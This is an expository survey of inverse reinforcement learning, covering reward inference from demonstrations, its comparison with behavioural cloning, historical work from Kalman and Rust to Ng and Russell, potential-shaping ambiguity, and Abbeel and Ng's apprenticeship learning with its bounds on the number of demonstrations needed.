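# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring reward functions from demonstrations, and how much data it takes

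## Rewards, demonstrations and two ways to learn from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the goal behind observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. IRL starts with recordings of an expert who already behaves well and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour a sensible choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives two older names for the problem, inverse optimal control and structural estimation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) lists early successes of IRL, including predicting what taxi drivers will do and planning footsteps for four-legged robots.

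The main alternative to IRL is behavioural cloning (BC), a simpler method that skips the reward and trains a model to do whatever the expert did in each situation. Much of the research on IRL is an argument about when inferring a reward first is worth the resources it takes, and people who disagree about this are often counting different resources.

### Why not write the reward by hand?

The standard illustration is highway driving, from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving needs a weight for each of these, and the weights determine how much extra speed justifies one more lane change. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but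 did not believe they could specify the weights. The goal is easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but nobody knows how to compute a driver's happiness from the positions and speeds of cars.

So engineers guess some weights, watch the resulting behaviour, and adjust. This often goes wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple sanity checks, applied them to reward functions from earlier research on self-driving, and reported "near-universal flaws". The right trade-off also varies with the region, the weather and the type of road, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) stresses, so weights that suit a dry motorway may be wrong for a wet city street. Even small mistakes matter, because optimisation can exploit a reward function in ways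 its designer never wanted, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*.

Driving instructors teach teenagers by showing them how to drive, rather than by giving them a list of weights. Abbeel and Ng use this as the model for learning from demonstrations. The approach requires someone who can perform the task well and consistently. Such people exist for driving, but it is less clear that they exist for many other tasks people would like machines to do. Gammelli and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning may be the better choice where a good simulator makes trials easy to run, though it still needs a reward.

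### Markov decision processes

Both approaches describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that makes one decision after another. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the standard ingredients:

- The *state* $s$ is a snapshot of everything the decision depends on. On the highway this might be the car's lane and speed and the positions of the cars around it.
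- The *action* $a$ is what the agent does next, such as braking or steering left.
- The *dynamics* are the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Other drivers are part of the dynamics, since they may or may not let the car in.
- The *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

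"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state holds all the information from the past that matters for what happens next. If the car is in the middle lane at a given speed with given neighbours, how it got there makes no difference. The assumption often fails with real sensors, because a camera shows only what is in view, but most of the theory still uses it.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is a complete driving style, including what to do in situations that may never come up. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and the agent's aim is to make their discounted sum large:

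$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Santana's example gives a reward of 1 at every step, forever, with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the discounted sum is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The first ten steps supply about 6.5 of that 10, so an agent with this discount factor optimizes mostly for its next ten steps. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator ran at ten steps per second, so ten steps cover one second of driving. Planning further ahead requires a discount factor much closer to 1. Other tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, so the sum stays finite even when $\gamma = 1$.

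The *value* of a policy is its discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the randomness in the dynamics and in the policy's own choices. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Most of the early work on IRL assumes a particular form of reward, a weighted sum of *features*. A feature is some measurable property of the state, for instance whether the car has just hit another or whether it is in the middle lane. With $k$ features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the reward is

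$$r(s) = w_1 \phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k \phi_k(s) = w \cdot \phi(s).$$

The designer supplies the features and the method has to find the weights. This form has a convenient consequence. The weights do not change over time, so they come out of the sum, and the value of a policy becomes

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

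The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature over a run. Two drivers with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng observe that the weighted sum can represent any reward if every state-action pair has its own feature, though there are then as many unknown weights as pairs.

In a simple example of how the weights affect behaviour, a driver gains 1 point for each step at the desired speed and loses 3 for each step spent too close to the car in front. Behind a slower car, holding speed earns $1 - 3 = -2$ per step and dropping back earns 0, so a driver who maximises reward drops back. If the penalty were 0.5, holding speed would earn 0.5 and the same driver would tailgate. Someone who watches the driver drop back can conclude only that the penalty is at least 1, because penalties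 of 3 and 300 explain the choice equally well.

### Copying actions and inferring rewards

BC treats the expert's record as a set of worked examples. Each example pairs a state with the action the expert took in it, and the method fits a policy by supervised learning, the same technique that trains a program to label photographs. In the common maximum-likelihood version it picks, from some family of policies such as neural networks of a given size, the one that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable:

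$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The result is a policy that can be used directly. The formula doesn't include a reward or the dynamics, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes this as the main attraction of BC, along with how little computation it needs. An early example of BC is ALVINN, a neural network from 1989 that steered a road vehicle.

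Besides demonstrations, IRL also needs a family of candidate rewards (say, all weightings of a list of features) and either the dynamics or an environment in which to try out policies. Gammelli and colleagues describe the loop that most IRL algorithms share. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, finds a policy that does well under them, compares that policy with the expert's behavior, and adjusts the weights to explain that behavior better. It repeats these steps until further changes make little difference.

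IRL requires knowledge of the dynamics because the expert's behaviour is the best choice under a given reward function only if no alternative would have earned more reward. The recordings show only what the expert did, not what would have happened if, for example, the driver had overtaken.

| | Behavioural cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert | Recorded states and actions | Recorded runs |
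| Also needed | A family of policies | A family of rewards, plus the dynamics or an environment for trials |
| Procedure | One supervised-learning fit | Revise the reward, solve for a policy, repeat |
| Output | A policy | A reward function, and usually a policy that does well under it |

Gammelli and colleagues compare behavioral cloning (BC) and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) using a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from example routes. BC might learn to turn right at a certain junction, but that wouldn't help at a junction the expert never visited. IRL might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and a planner can apply that preference to any street on the map.

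Researchers disagree about whether it is generally worthwhile to learn a reward first. Abbeel and Ng argue for learning the reward because the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Ho and Ermon question the need for this step, since a reward explains the expert's behaviour but doesn't directly specify how the learner should act, and many IRL papers judge their methods by the resulting actions anyway. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) offers a more useful test, which is whether the reward or the policy describes the behaviour more concisely. For a four-legged robot on rough ground, a rule about which footholds are stable carries over to new terrain, unlike a record of past footholds. For handling objects, it is often hard to say which features of the scene matter, but the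 typical motion may be learnable directly. Abbeel and Ng's presupposition therefore looks right for the walking robot but doubtful for handling objects.

### What "data-efficient" can mean

Cevher (2025) writes in *Lecture 7* that IRL "explains the expert's behavior but has poor sample complexity and scalability". Sample complexity is the amount of data a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) write in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL "can enable learning from a smaller number of expert demonstrations" than BC. The two claims are compatible because they concern different quantities.

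Ren and colleagues count demonstrations, which take an expert's time. But demonstrations vary widely in length. One in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator lasted two minutes and contained 1,200 time steps, while those in Ho and Ermon's experiments contained about 50 state-action pairs each. Ten demonstrations could therefore contain about 500 recorded decisions or 12,000.

Cevher does not specify which samples the verdict refers to, but later in the same lecture complains that the reinforcement-learning step inside IRL is resource-intensive and requires knowledge of the dynamics. That points to a second requirement besides demonstrations, namely environment interactions, the trials a learner runs without an expert. Ren and colleagues likewise describe such trials as unsafe and slow in the real world, and say they take a lot of computation in simulation. BC runs no trials during training. A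 method can therefore need few demonstrations but many trials. Ho and Ermon say this about their own algorithm, which they call "quite sample efficient in terms of expert data" but concede is not sample efficient in terms of interaction.

Knowledge of the dynamics is a third requirement, and it is easy to overlook because it is often given. If the designer already has an accurate model, a planner can work out the best policy for each candidate reward without physical trials. Abbeel and Ng gave their algorithm an exact planner in their grid-world experiments, and they explain in a footnote that they cared mainly about how many times the expert must demonstrate the task. Their demonstration counts therefore leave out whatever would have been needed to learn the model.

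Finally, the two approaches differ in how much computation they need. BC fits its policy once, while IRL solves a planning or reinforcement-learning problem each time it revises the reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the extra computation as a general drawback of the approach. Engineers can partly substitute computation for dangerous trials by using a simulator, and a good model removes the need for many trials. Demonstrations are harder to replace because a person has to provide them. Experiments and proofs are needed to establish how many demonstrations each approach requires, since the two quotations don't settle it.

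### Copying the expert here, or acting well elsewhere

Comparisons also mislead when two people want different results from the same recordings. One may want a car that drives like the expert on the expert's road, while the other wants to learn what the expert was trying to achieve and apply it on another road or in another vehicle. Cevher's lecture uses "imitation learning" only for the first aim and "inverse reinforcement learning" for the second, but Gammelli and colleagues classify both methods as imitation learning, so the labels don't reliably distinguish the two aims.

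Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure imitation and reward recovery separately. For imitation, they measure how much the learner's probability distribution over whole sequences of states and actions differs from the expert's. For reward recovery, they measure the distance between the estimated reward weights and a reference set of weights. Only the first measure applies to BC, which doesn't estimate a reward.

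Suppose the expert drives a small car and the learner will drive a loaded lorry. The lorry takes much longer to stop, so braking where the car driver brakes would be dangerous. The car driver's dislike of small gaps is still a good guide, and a learner that combines it with the lorry's dynamics will brake earlier, even though no one demonstrated this. To do so, the learner needs either a model of the lorry or practice driving one. It also needs to have recovered the right reward, or one near enough. Imitating the expert perfectly on the original road doesn't guarantee that, because other rewards could have produced the same driving there.

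## 1964–2000: The inverse problem is stated and found to have many answers

Control engineers, economists and computer scientists all studied this problem, and each group found that many different goals fit the same behaviour. They dealt with this ambiguity differently, partly because they wanted to use the inferred goals for different purposes.

### Which costs does a controller minimise?

By the early 1960s engineers could compute the best way to control a system once someone had chosen a cost to minimise. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, and Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took up the reverse question. Kalman asked for all the costs that make a given control law optimal. A control law, or policy, is a rule that sets the control input from the current state, and a cost is a reward with the sign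 flipped. Kalman gave a complete analysis under strong assumptions: the system and the law are both linear and constant over time, the engineer can measure every state variable, the cost is quadratic with constant coefficients, and there is only one control input.

In a one-variable example, a deviation $x$ from some target grows by itself, with $\dot{x} = x + u$, and the control $u = -kx$ pushes back in proportion. The cost is the integral over time of $qx^2 + u^2$, where $q$ weighs deviation against effort. The standard optimality equation then gives $q = k^2 - 2k$, so a controller with $k = 3$ is optimal for $q = 3$. A controller with $k = 1.5$ also brings the deviation back to zero, but it would need $q = -0.75$, which rewards deviation. So a controller that stabilizes the system may not be optimal for any cost of this form that penalizes deviation.

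Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed how much this depends on which costs one allows. If the family of costs is narrow, some behaviour is not optimal for any of them. But if the cost may include a product of state and control, every linear system whose control depends only on the present state is optimal for some quadratic cost. In the one-variable case, one such cost is $(u + kx)^2$, which is zero exactly when the controller follows its own law, $u = -kx$. This works for any $k$, but it does not explain the behaviour, because the cost only restates the law.

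### Estimating preferences from a bus depot

Economists wanted to know people's preferences to predict how they would respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a recent example. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over time, so a model that only summarises past purchases gives almost no information about the effect of a lower tax, while a model of what buyers want can at least produce a prediction. The economists' distinction between "reduced-form" models of behaviour and "structural" models of preferences is close to the one between BC and IRL.

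The classic study is John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). It examined the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin. According to the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1*, Zurcher decided each month whether to keep each bus's engine and do routine maintenance or pay a large one-time cost to replace it. Rust wanted to infer the payoffs that Zurcher was most likely maximising.

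There was an immediate statistical obstacle. An optimal policy normally picks one action in each state, but real records show different choices in what looks like the same state, and a model that gives one of those choices zero probability can't fit the data at all. Rust's solution was to assume that the decision maker sees something the economist doesn't, such as an odd noise from one engine. These hidden factors add a random amount to the payoff of each action. If they follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the choice probabilities have a simple formula:

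$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted total the manager can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on, leaving out this month's hidden factors, and $\sigma$ is the size of those factors. Better actions are more likely, and as $\sigma$ shrinks the best one becomes nearly certain. (Machine-learning researchers later reached the same formula through entropy.)

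Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has two loops. The outer loop searches for the payoff parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For each set of parameters it tries, the inner loop solves the whole decision problem to get the $Q$ values, which determine the probability of those choices. If the inner loop uses Newton's method, the number of operations in each step grows with the cube of the number of states, and these steps are repeated for every set of parameters.

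Hotz and Miller (1993) found a way to avoid the repeated solving. An economist can estimate from the record how often the decision maker takes each action in each state, and use those frequencies as the policy. The economist then computes, just once, how much of each payoff feature the decision maker will accumulate in the long run. After that, trying new weights takes little computation. But frequencies from a limited record are noisy, so the method uses data less efficiently than Rust's. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) later recovered the lost precision by repeating the procedure, feeding the improved choice probabilities back in each time.

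Neither method requires the economist to run any trials. Both need the dynamics, but economists usually assume that people's beliefs about what will happen next match the actual frequencies, which they estimate from the same records. The only data structural estimation needs is therefore observed behaviour, though it also relies heavily on computation and on assumptions about beliefs.

Even unlimited records leave the payoffs undetermined. With two actions, keep and replace, every state has two unknown payoffs, but the record gives only one independent number, the probability of replacing. In general, each state has one more unknown payoff than it has independent choice probabilities, so economists usually fix the payoff of one action in each state in advance. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can fit the observed choices perfectly and still give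 wrong predictions for a changed environment.

### Russell's statement of the problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named inverse reinforcement learning and stated the general problem. In a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), he asked how to determine the reward an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour in varied circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment. His motivations, according to an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, included working out the hidden rewards of people and animals and teaching a machine by demonstration. Rawat and Rust describe the economic and machine-learning lines of work as having independent origins, but the two weren't entirely separate, since Russell cited a paper by Rust and one by the economist Thomas Sargent on labour demand.

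Russell also argued that a reward transfers better than a policy. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) note that even slightly noisier dynamics can make a learned policy unusable. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell's 1998 paper with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

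### When is a policy optimal for a reward?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They considered a finite set of states, known dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state. Their condition uses these symbols:

- $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of rewards, one number per state.
- $P_\pi$ is a table of probabilities. Its row for state $s$ holds the chance of each next state when the expert follows policy $\pi$ from $s$.
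- $P_a$ is the same kind of table for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here strictly between 0 and 1.

The derivation has two steps. First, let $V$ be the list of values, the discounted total reward the expert collects from each starting state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next, so $V = \mathbf{r} + \gamma P_\pi V$. Rearranging gives

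$$V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\mathbf{r}.$$

The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is less than 1. It equals $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, which adds up the discounted visits the expert will make to each state.

Second, the policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action improves on it in any state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out this step. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns $r(s)$ plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. Since $r(s)$ is the same for every action, only the next state matters, and the requirement becomes $P_\pi V \ge P_a V$ in every row. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives the condition, for every action $a$:

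$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\,\mathbf{r} \ge 0$$

Each row compares the expert's choice in one state with one alternative. The rewards that satisfy every row make up the *feasible reward set*.

Setting $\mathbf{r} = 0$ makes the left side zero for any policy and dynamics, so the condition always holds. With zero reward in every state, an agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, so all behaviour is optimal. The set also contains every reward that is constant across states, and every positive multiple of any reward in the set.

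In a simple example, a world has two states, L and R, and two actions, "stay" and "move", where "move" always leads to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert moves from L to R and then stays there. The values are $V(R) = 10\,r(R)$ and $V(L) = r(L) + 9\,r(R)$. All the inequalities reduce to $V(R) \ge V(L)$, which means $r(R) \ge r(L)$, so an observer learns only that R's reward is at least as high as L's.

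That is harmless with two states, because all the rewards that are higher in R than in L differ only in scale and in an added constant. It becomes a problem with a third state, D, if the agent can reach any state from any other in one step. An expert who always heads for R shows that R is at least as good as either L or D, but not how L and D compare. If R later closes, a learner with this expert's demonstrations has no basis for choosing between L and D.

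### Picking one reward with a linear programme

Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing one member of the feasible set. They suggested preferring a reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, their procedure maximises the gap between the expert's action and the next-best action, subtracts a penalty for large rewards, and keeps the rewards within a fixed bound. In symbols:

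$$\max_{\mathbf{r}} \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne \pi(s)} \big[(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\mathbf{r}\big]_s \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |r(s)|$$

The maximisation is over feasible rewards with $|r(s)| \le r_{\max}$. Without the bound, doubling every reward would double the gap, and there might be no best answer. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes the rewards of most states to exactly zero. A standard rewriting of the minimum and the absolute values makes the whole problem linear, so an ordinary linear-programming solver can find the answer quickly.

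In the three-state world with rewards between −1 and 1, the programme with $\lambda = 1$ gives R a reward of 1 and both L and D a reward of −1. With $\lambda = 2$ it gives R a reward of 1 and the other two 0. Above $\lambda = 3$ it returns the all-zero reward. The first two solutions rate L and D as equally good solely because of the objective, since the expert never showed indifference between them.

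This is why the rule is only a heuristic, and Ng and Russell presented it as one. An expert may well choose between two nearly equal options, and then a reward that separates them widely is wrong. Other objectives are also reasonable. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) gives one that sums the gaps over all the alternatives instead of using only the gap to the next-best one, and the demonstrations can't determine which version is right. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir later showed that Ng and Russell's approach amounts to assuming in advance that most rewards are near zero. That is reasonable for a task with a single goal, but much less so for driving, where many considerations matter at every moment.

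Large or continuous state spaces need further compromises. Parr notes that a continuous space has too many states to write a constraint for each, so the method samples states. It also builds the reward from features. Because no reward in the chosen family might make the expert optimal, the method penalises violated constraints instead of forbidding them.

Both of these versions assume that the learner knows the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in states that never came up. Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only recorded runs of the expert. It starts with a random policy and looks for feature weights under which the expert's estimated value exceeds that of the policies found so far. It then solves for the best policy under those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. The algorithm uses the expert's runs only to estimate the expert's value, and it must run each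 new policy many times to estimate that policy's value. Each repetition therefore requires more trials but no new demonstrations. Parr calls it "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

### Three small experiments

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on three toy problems. The GitHub user Shaz-5 later re-implemented these experiments and described their set-ups in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. In the first, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the lower-left corner to the upper-right one, with a 30% chance on each step of going in a random direction. Only one state carries a reward. Four actions and 25 states give 75 inequalities on 25 unknown rewards. On this grid, Ng and Russell found that a larger $\lambda$ produced a simpler reward, and Shaz-5's version recovered a reward close to the true one.

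The second problem was the "mountain car", a standard test in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until it gets there. The candidate rewards combined 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position, and Shaz-5's recovered reward had the same general structure as the true one. The third problem was a continuous version of the grid, a unit square with a reward of 1 in one corner region. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus some noise. This problem tested the algorithm that learns from recorded runs, and Shaz-5 describes the solutions as reasonable.

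These results show that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold, but they are weak evidence that the algorithms work otherwise. The experimenters knew the true reward and used experts that were optimal for it. Both grids also reward a single place, which is the kind of reward the penalty favours. As The Gradient notes, Ng and Russell named suboptimal experts as an important problem for later work.

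### Potential shaping

A year before that paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had described a more troublesome source of ambiguity while studying something else. Designers of reinforcement learners often add bonus rewards for progress, to speed up training, and the bonuses can change which behaviour is best. The three authors found a kind of bonus that never does. Choose any function $h$ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state, and replace the reward $r$ with

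$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the dynamics. The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over a run these terms cancel:

$$\big(\gamma h(s_1) - h(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma h(s_2) - h(s_1)\big) + \dots = -h(s_0)$$

This holds for any bounded $h$, since discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The designer of a reinforcement learner can therefore change the reward from $r$ to $r'$ without changing which policy is best, but an observer trying to infer the reward can't distinguish the two, however many demonstrations the expert provides.

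In the world with only L and R, suppose the true reward is 1 for each step in R, and let $h(L) = 0$ and $h(R) = 10$. The reward for moving from L to R is now $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. The reward for staying in R is $1 + 9 - 10 = 0$, and the reward for moving back to L is $1 + 0 - 10 = -9$.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Next state | Next state after rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
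| L, stay | 0 | 0 | L | R |
| L, move | 0 | 9 | R | L |
| R, stay | 1 | 0 | R | R |
| R, move | 1 | −9 | L | L |

The best policy is the same under both rewards. From L, moving at once earns a shaped total of 9, while waiting one step first earns 8.1. From R, staying earns 0, while leaving and coming straight back earns $-9 + 0.9 \times 9 = -0.9$. That detour also lowers the total by 0.9 under the true reward, from 10 to 9.1.

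If L is rewired so that "move" leaves the agent in L and "stay" takes it to R, an agent with the true reward adapts by choosing "stay" in L and collects a discounted total of 9. An agent with the shaped table still gets 9 points for "move" in L, so it chooses "move" forever, for a shaped total of $9/(1-0.9) = 90$ and a true reward of zero. Even an agent that starts in R will leave, because losing 9 points once to reach L gives a total of $-9 + 0.9 \times 90 = 72$, against 0 for staying. The 9 points were originally for reaching R, but the table assigns them to "move", which no longer leads there. Recomputing the shaping terms with the new dynamics would assign the points to "stay", and the agent would behave well, but that requires knowing $h$, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

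Russell's argument about transfer therefore holds for the expert's true reward but not for every reward that explains the expert's behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that, in the economists' model with $\sigma = 1$, the reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, always fits perfectly. It is the true reward with the expert's own values as the potential. In that model, an agent that follows this reward chooses each action exactly as often as the expert did, under any new dynamics. In this extreme case IRL is no better than BC, because the reward only stores the expert's policy.

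More demonstrations of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity. The observer has to either watch the expert under different dynamics or restrict the possible rewards beforehand, as economists do when they fix the payoff of one action.

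## 2004–2008: Performing as well as the expert without finding the true reward

Many rewards explain the same behaviour, but a learner that only has to act well may not need to know which one is right. Abbeel and Ng based apprenticeship learning (2004) on this idea. Their learner has to do nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, which it never sees and may never recover. With this easier goal, they could prove how many demonstrations are enough.

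### Why matching features is enough

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ holds its feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights $w^*$ add up to at most 1, so no step earns more than 1. Let $\mu_E$ be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner finds a policy $\pi$ for which the straight-line distance between $\mu(\pi)$ and $\mu_E$ is at most $\epsilon$. Then

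$$\begin{aligned}
|V(\pi) - V(\pi_E)| &= |w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \\
&\le \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \\
&\le 1 \cdot \epsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths), and the third holds because the length of $w^*$ is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Because the argument never uses the actual value of $w^*$, a policy that matches the expert's features does about as well as the expert under every reward of this form, including the true one.

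The guarantee covers only the features on the designer's list. If the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum of those features, the learner's loss grows in proportion to the largest difference between the two. But if the designer leaves out pedestrians, a car can match the expert on every listed feature and still hit one.

### Finding a policy that matches

The algorithm builds up a list of policies:

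1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin $t$.
3. If $t \le \epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy under those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It resembles Ng and Russell's procedure for recorded runs, but the limit on the length of $w$ turns the linear programme into a quadratic one. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem.

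Suppose a car can drive in any of three lanes, and the two features are the shares of time it spends in the middle and right lanes. The expert's shares are $(0.4, 0.6)$. The algorithm starts with a policy that always stays left, $(0, 0)$. The weights that give the expert the largest advantage over this policy point in the direction $(0.4, 0.6)$, and the best policy under them always stays right, $(0, 1)$. The weights that give the expert the largest advantage over both policies are $(1, 0)$, which reward only the middle lane, so the next policy always stays in the middle. No weights now score the expert above all three policies, so the algorithm stops.

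A mixture of two of the three policies matches the expert, although no single policy does. Before each run, the learner picks the middle-lane policy with probability 0.4 or the right-lane policy with probability 0.6, and follows it to the end. With $k$ features, a mixture of at most $k + 1$ policies is always enough. Alternatively, a person can look through the list and choose one policy, since at least one comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert under the true reward.

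The last weights in the example reward only the middle lane, though the expert spent more time in the right one. An agent that optimised them would never use the right lane, so the weights are a poor estimate of what the expert wanted. The mixture may also behave very differently from the expert. It never changes lanes during a run, while the expert may have changed every minute, and the two features don't capture that difference. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto list this as a difficulty with feature matching, which gives no clear way to choose among several matching policies. Maximum-entropy methods later provided a way to choose.

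Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which needs no quadratic programming. It tracks the feature expectations of the current mixture, $\bar\mu$, and uses $\mu_E - \bar\mu$ as the weights. After finding the best policy under those weights, it moves $\bar\mu$ along the straight line towards that policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point nearest to $\mu_E$. In the lane example, the distance to the expert falls from 0.72 to 0.40, 0.21 and then 0.17. Progress slows because the mixture still includes the useless always-left policy, which has 23% of the weight after three steps.

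In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019), Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues recognised the projection method as a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation technique from 1956. They borrowed an improvement to that algorithm called "away steps", which take weight off bad policies directly. The number of iterations then grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ instead of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$. Each iteration requires solving a full planning problem, so this saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

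### How many demonstrations are enough?

Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems, which hold for both versions of the algorithm. The first limits the number of iterations to

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right).$$

This assumes that the learner knows $\mu_E$ exactly. In practice it has to estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging over $m$ demonstrations, and the second theorem says that the learner comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert's value, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

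$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The proof splits the error $\epsilon$ equally between the estimate and the algorithm's stopping rule. If the estimate of every feature is within $\epsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$ of the truth, the whole vector is within $\epsilon/2$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its mean, gives the number of runs needed for one feature. The logarithm comes from requiring all $k$ estimates to be this accurate at once.

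The quantity $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the loss per step, on a scale where the best possible step earns 1. With 10 features, $\epsilon(1-\gamma) = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $2{,}000 \times \log 400$, or about 12,000 demonstrations. Halving the permitted loss would quadruple that number. The formula doesn't include the number of states, so it gives the same answer for a map of a hundred cells as for a map of a million.

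Twelve thousand demonstrations are enough, but far fewer may also be enough. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, soon proved a bound without the factor $k$ in front, but with a permitted error at most a third as large, which multiplies the number of demonstrations by nine. Their formula therefore gives a smaller number only when $k$, the number of features, is greater than nine. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated both formulas on grid worlds with four features. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the learner loses at most a tenth of the gap between the best policy and a random one, the older formula gives about 1.6 million demonstrations and the newer one about 3.7 million. Trinh and colleagues call such bounds "highly impractical".

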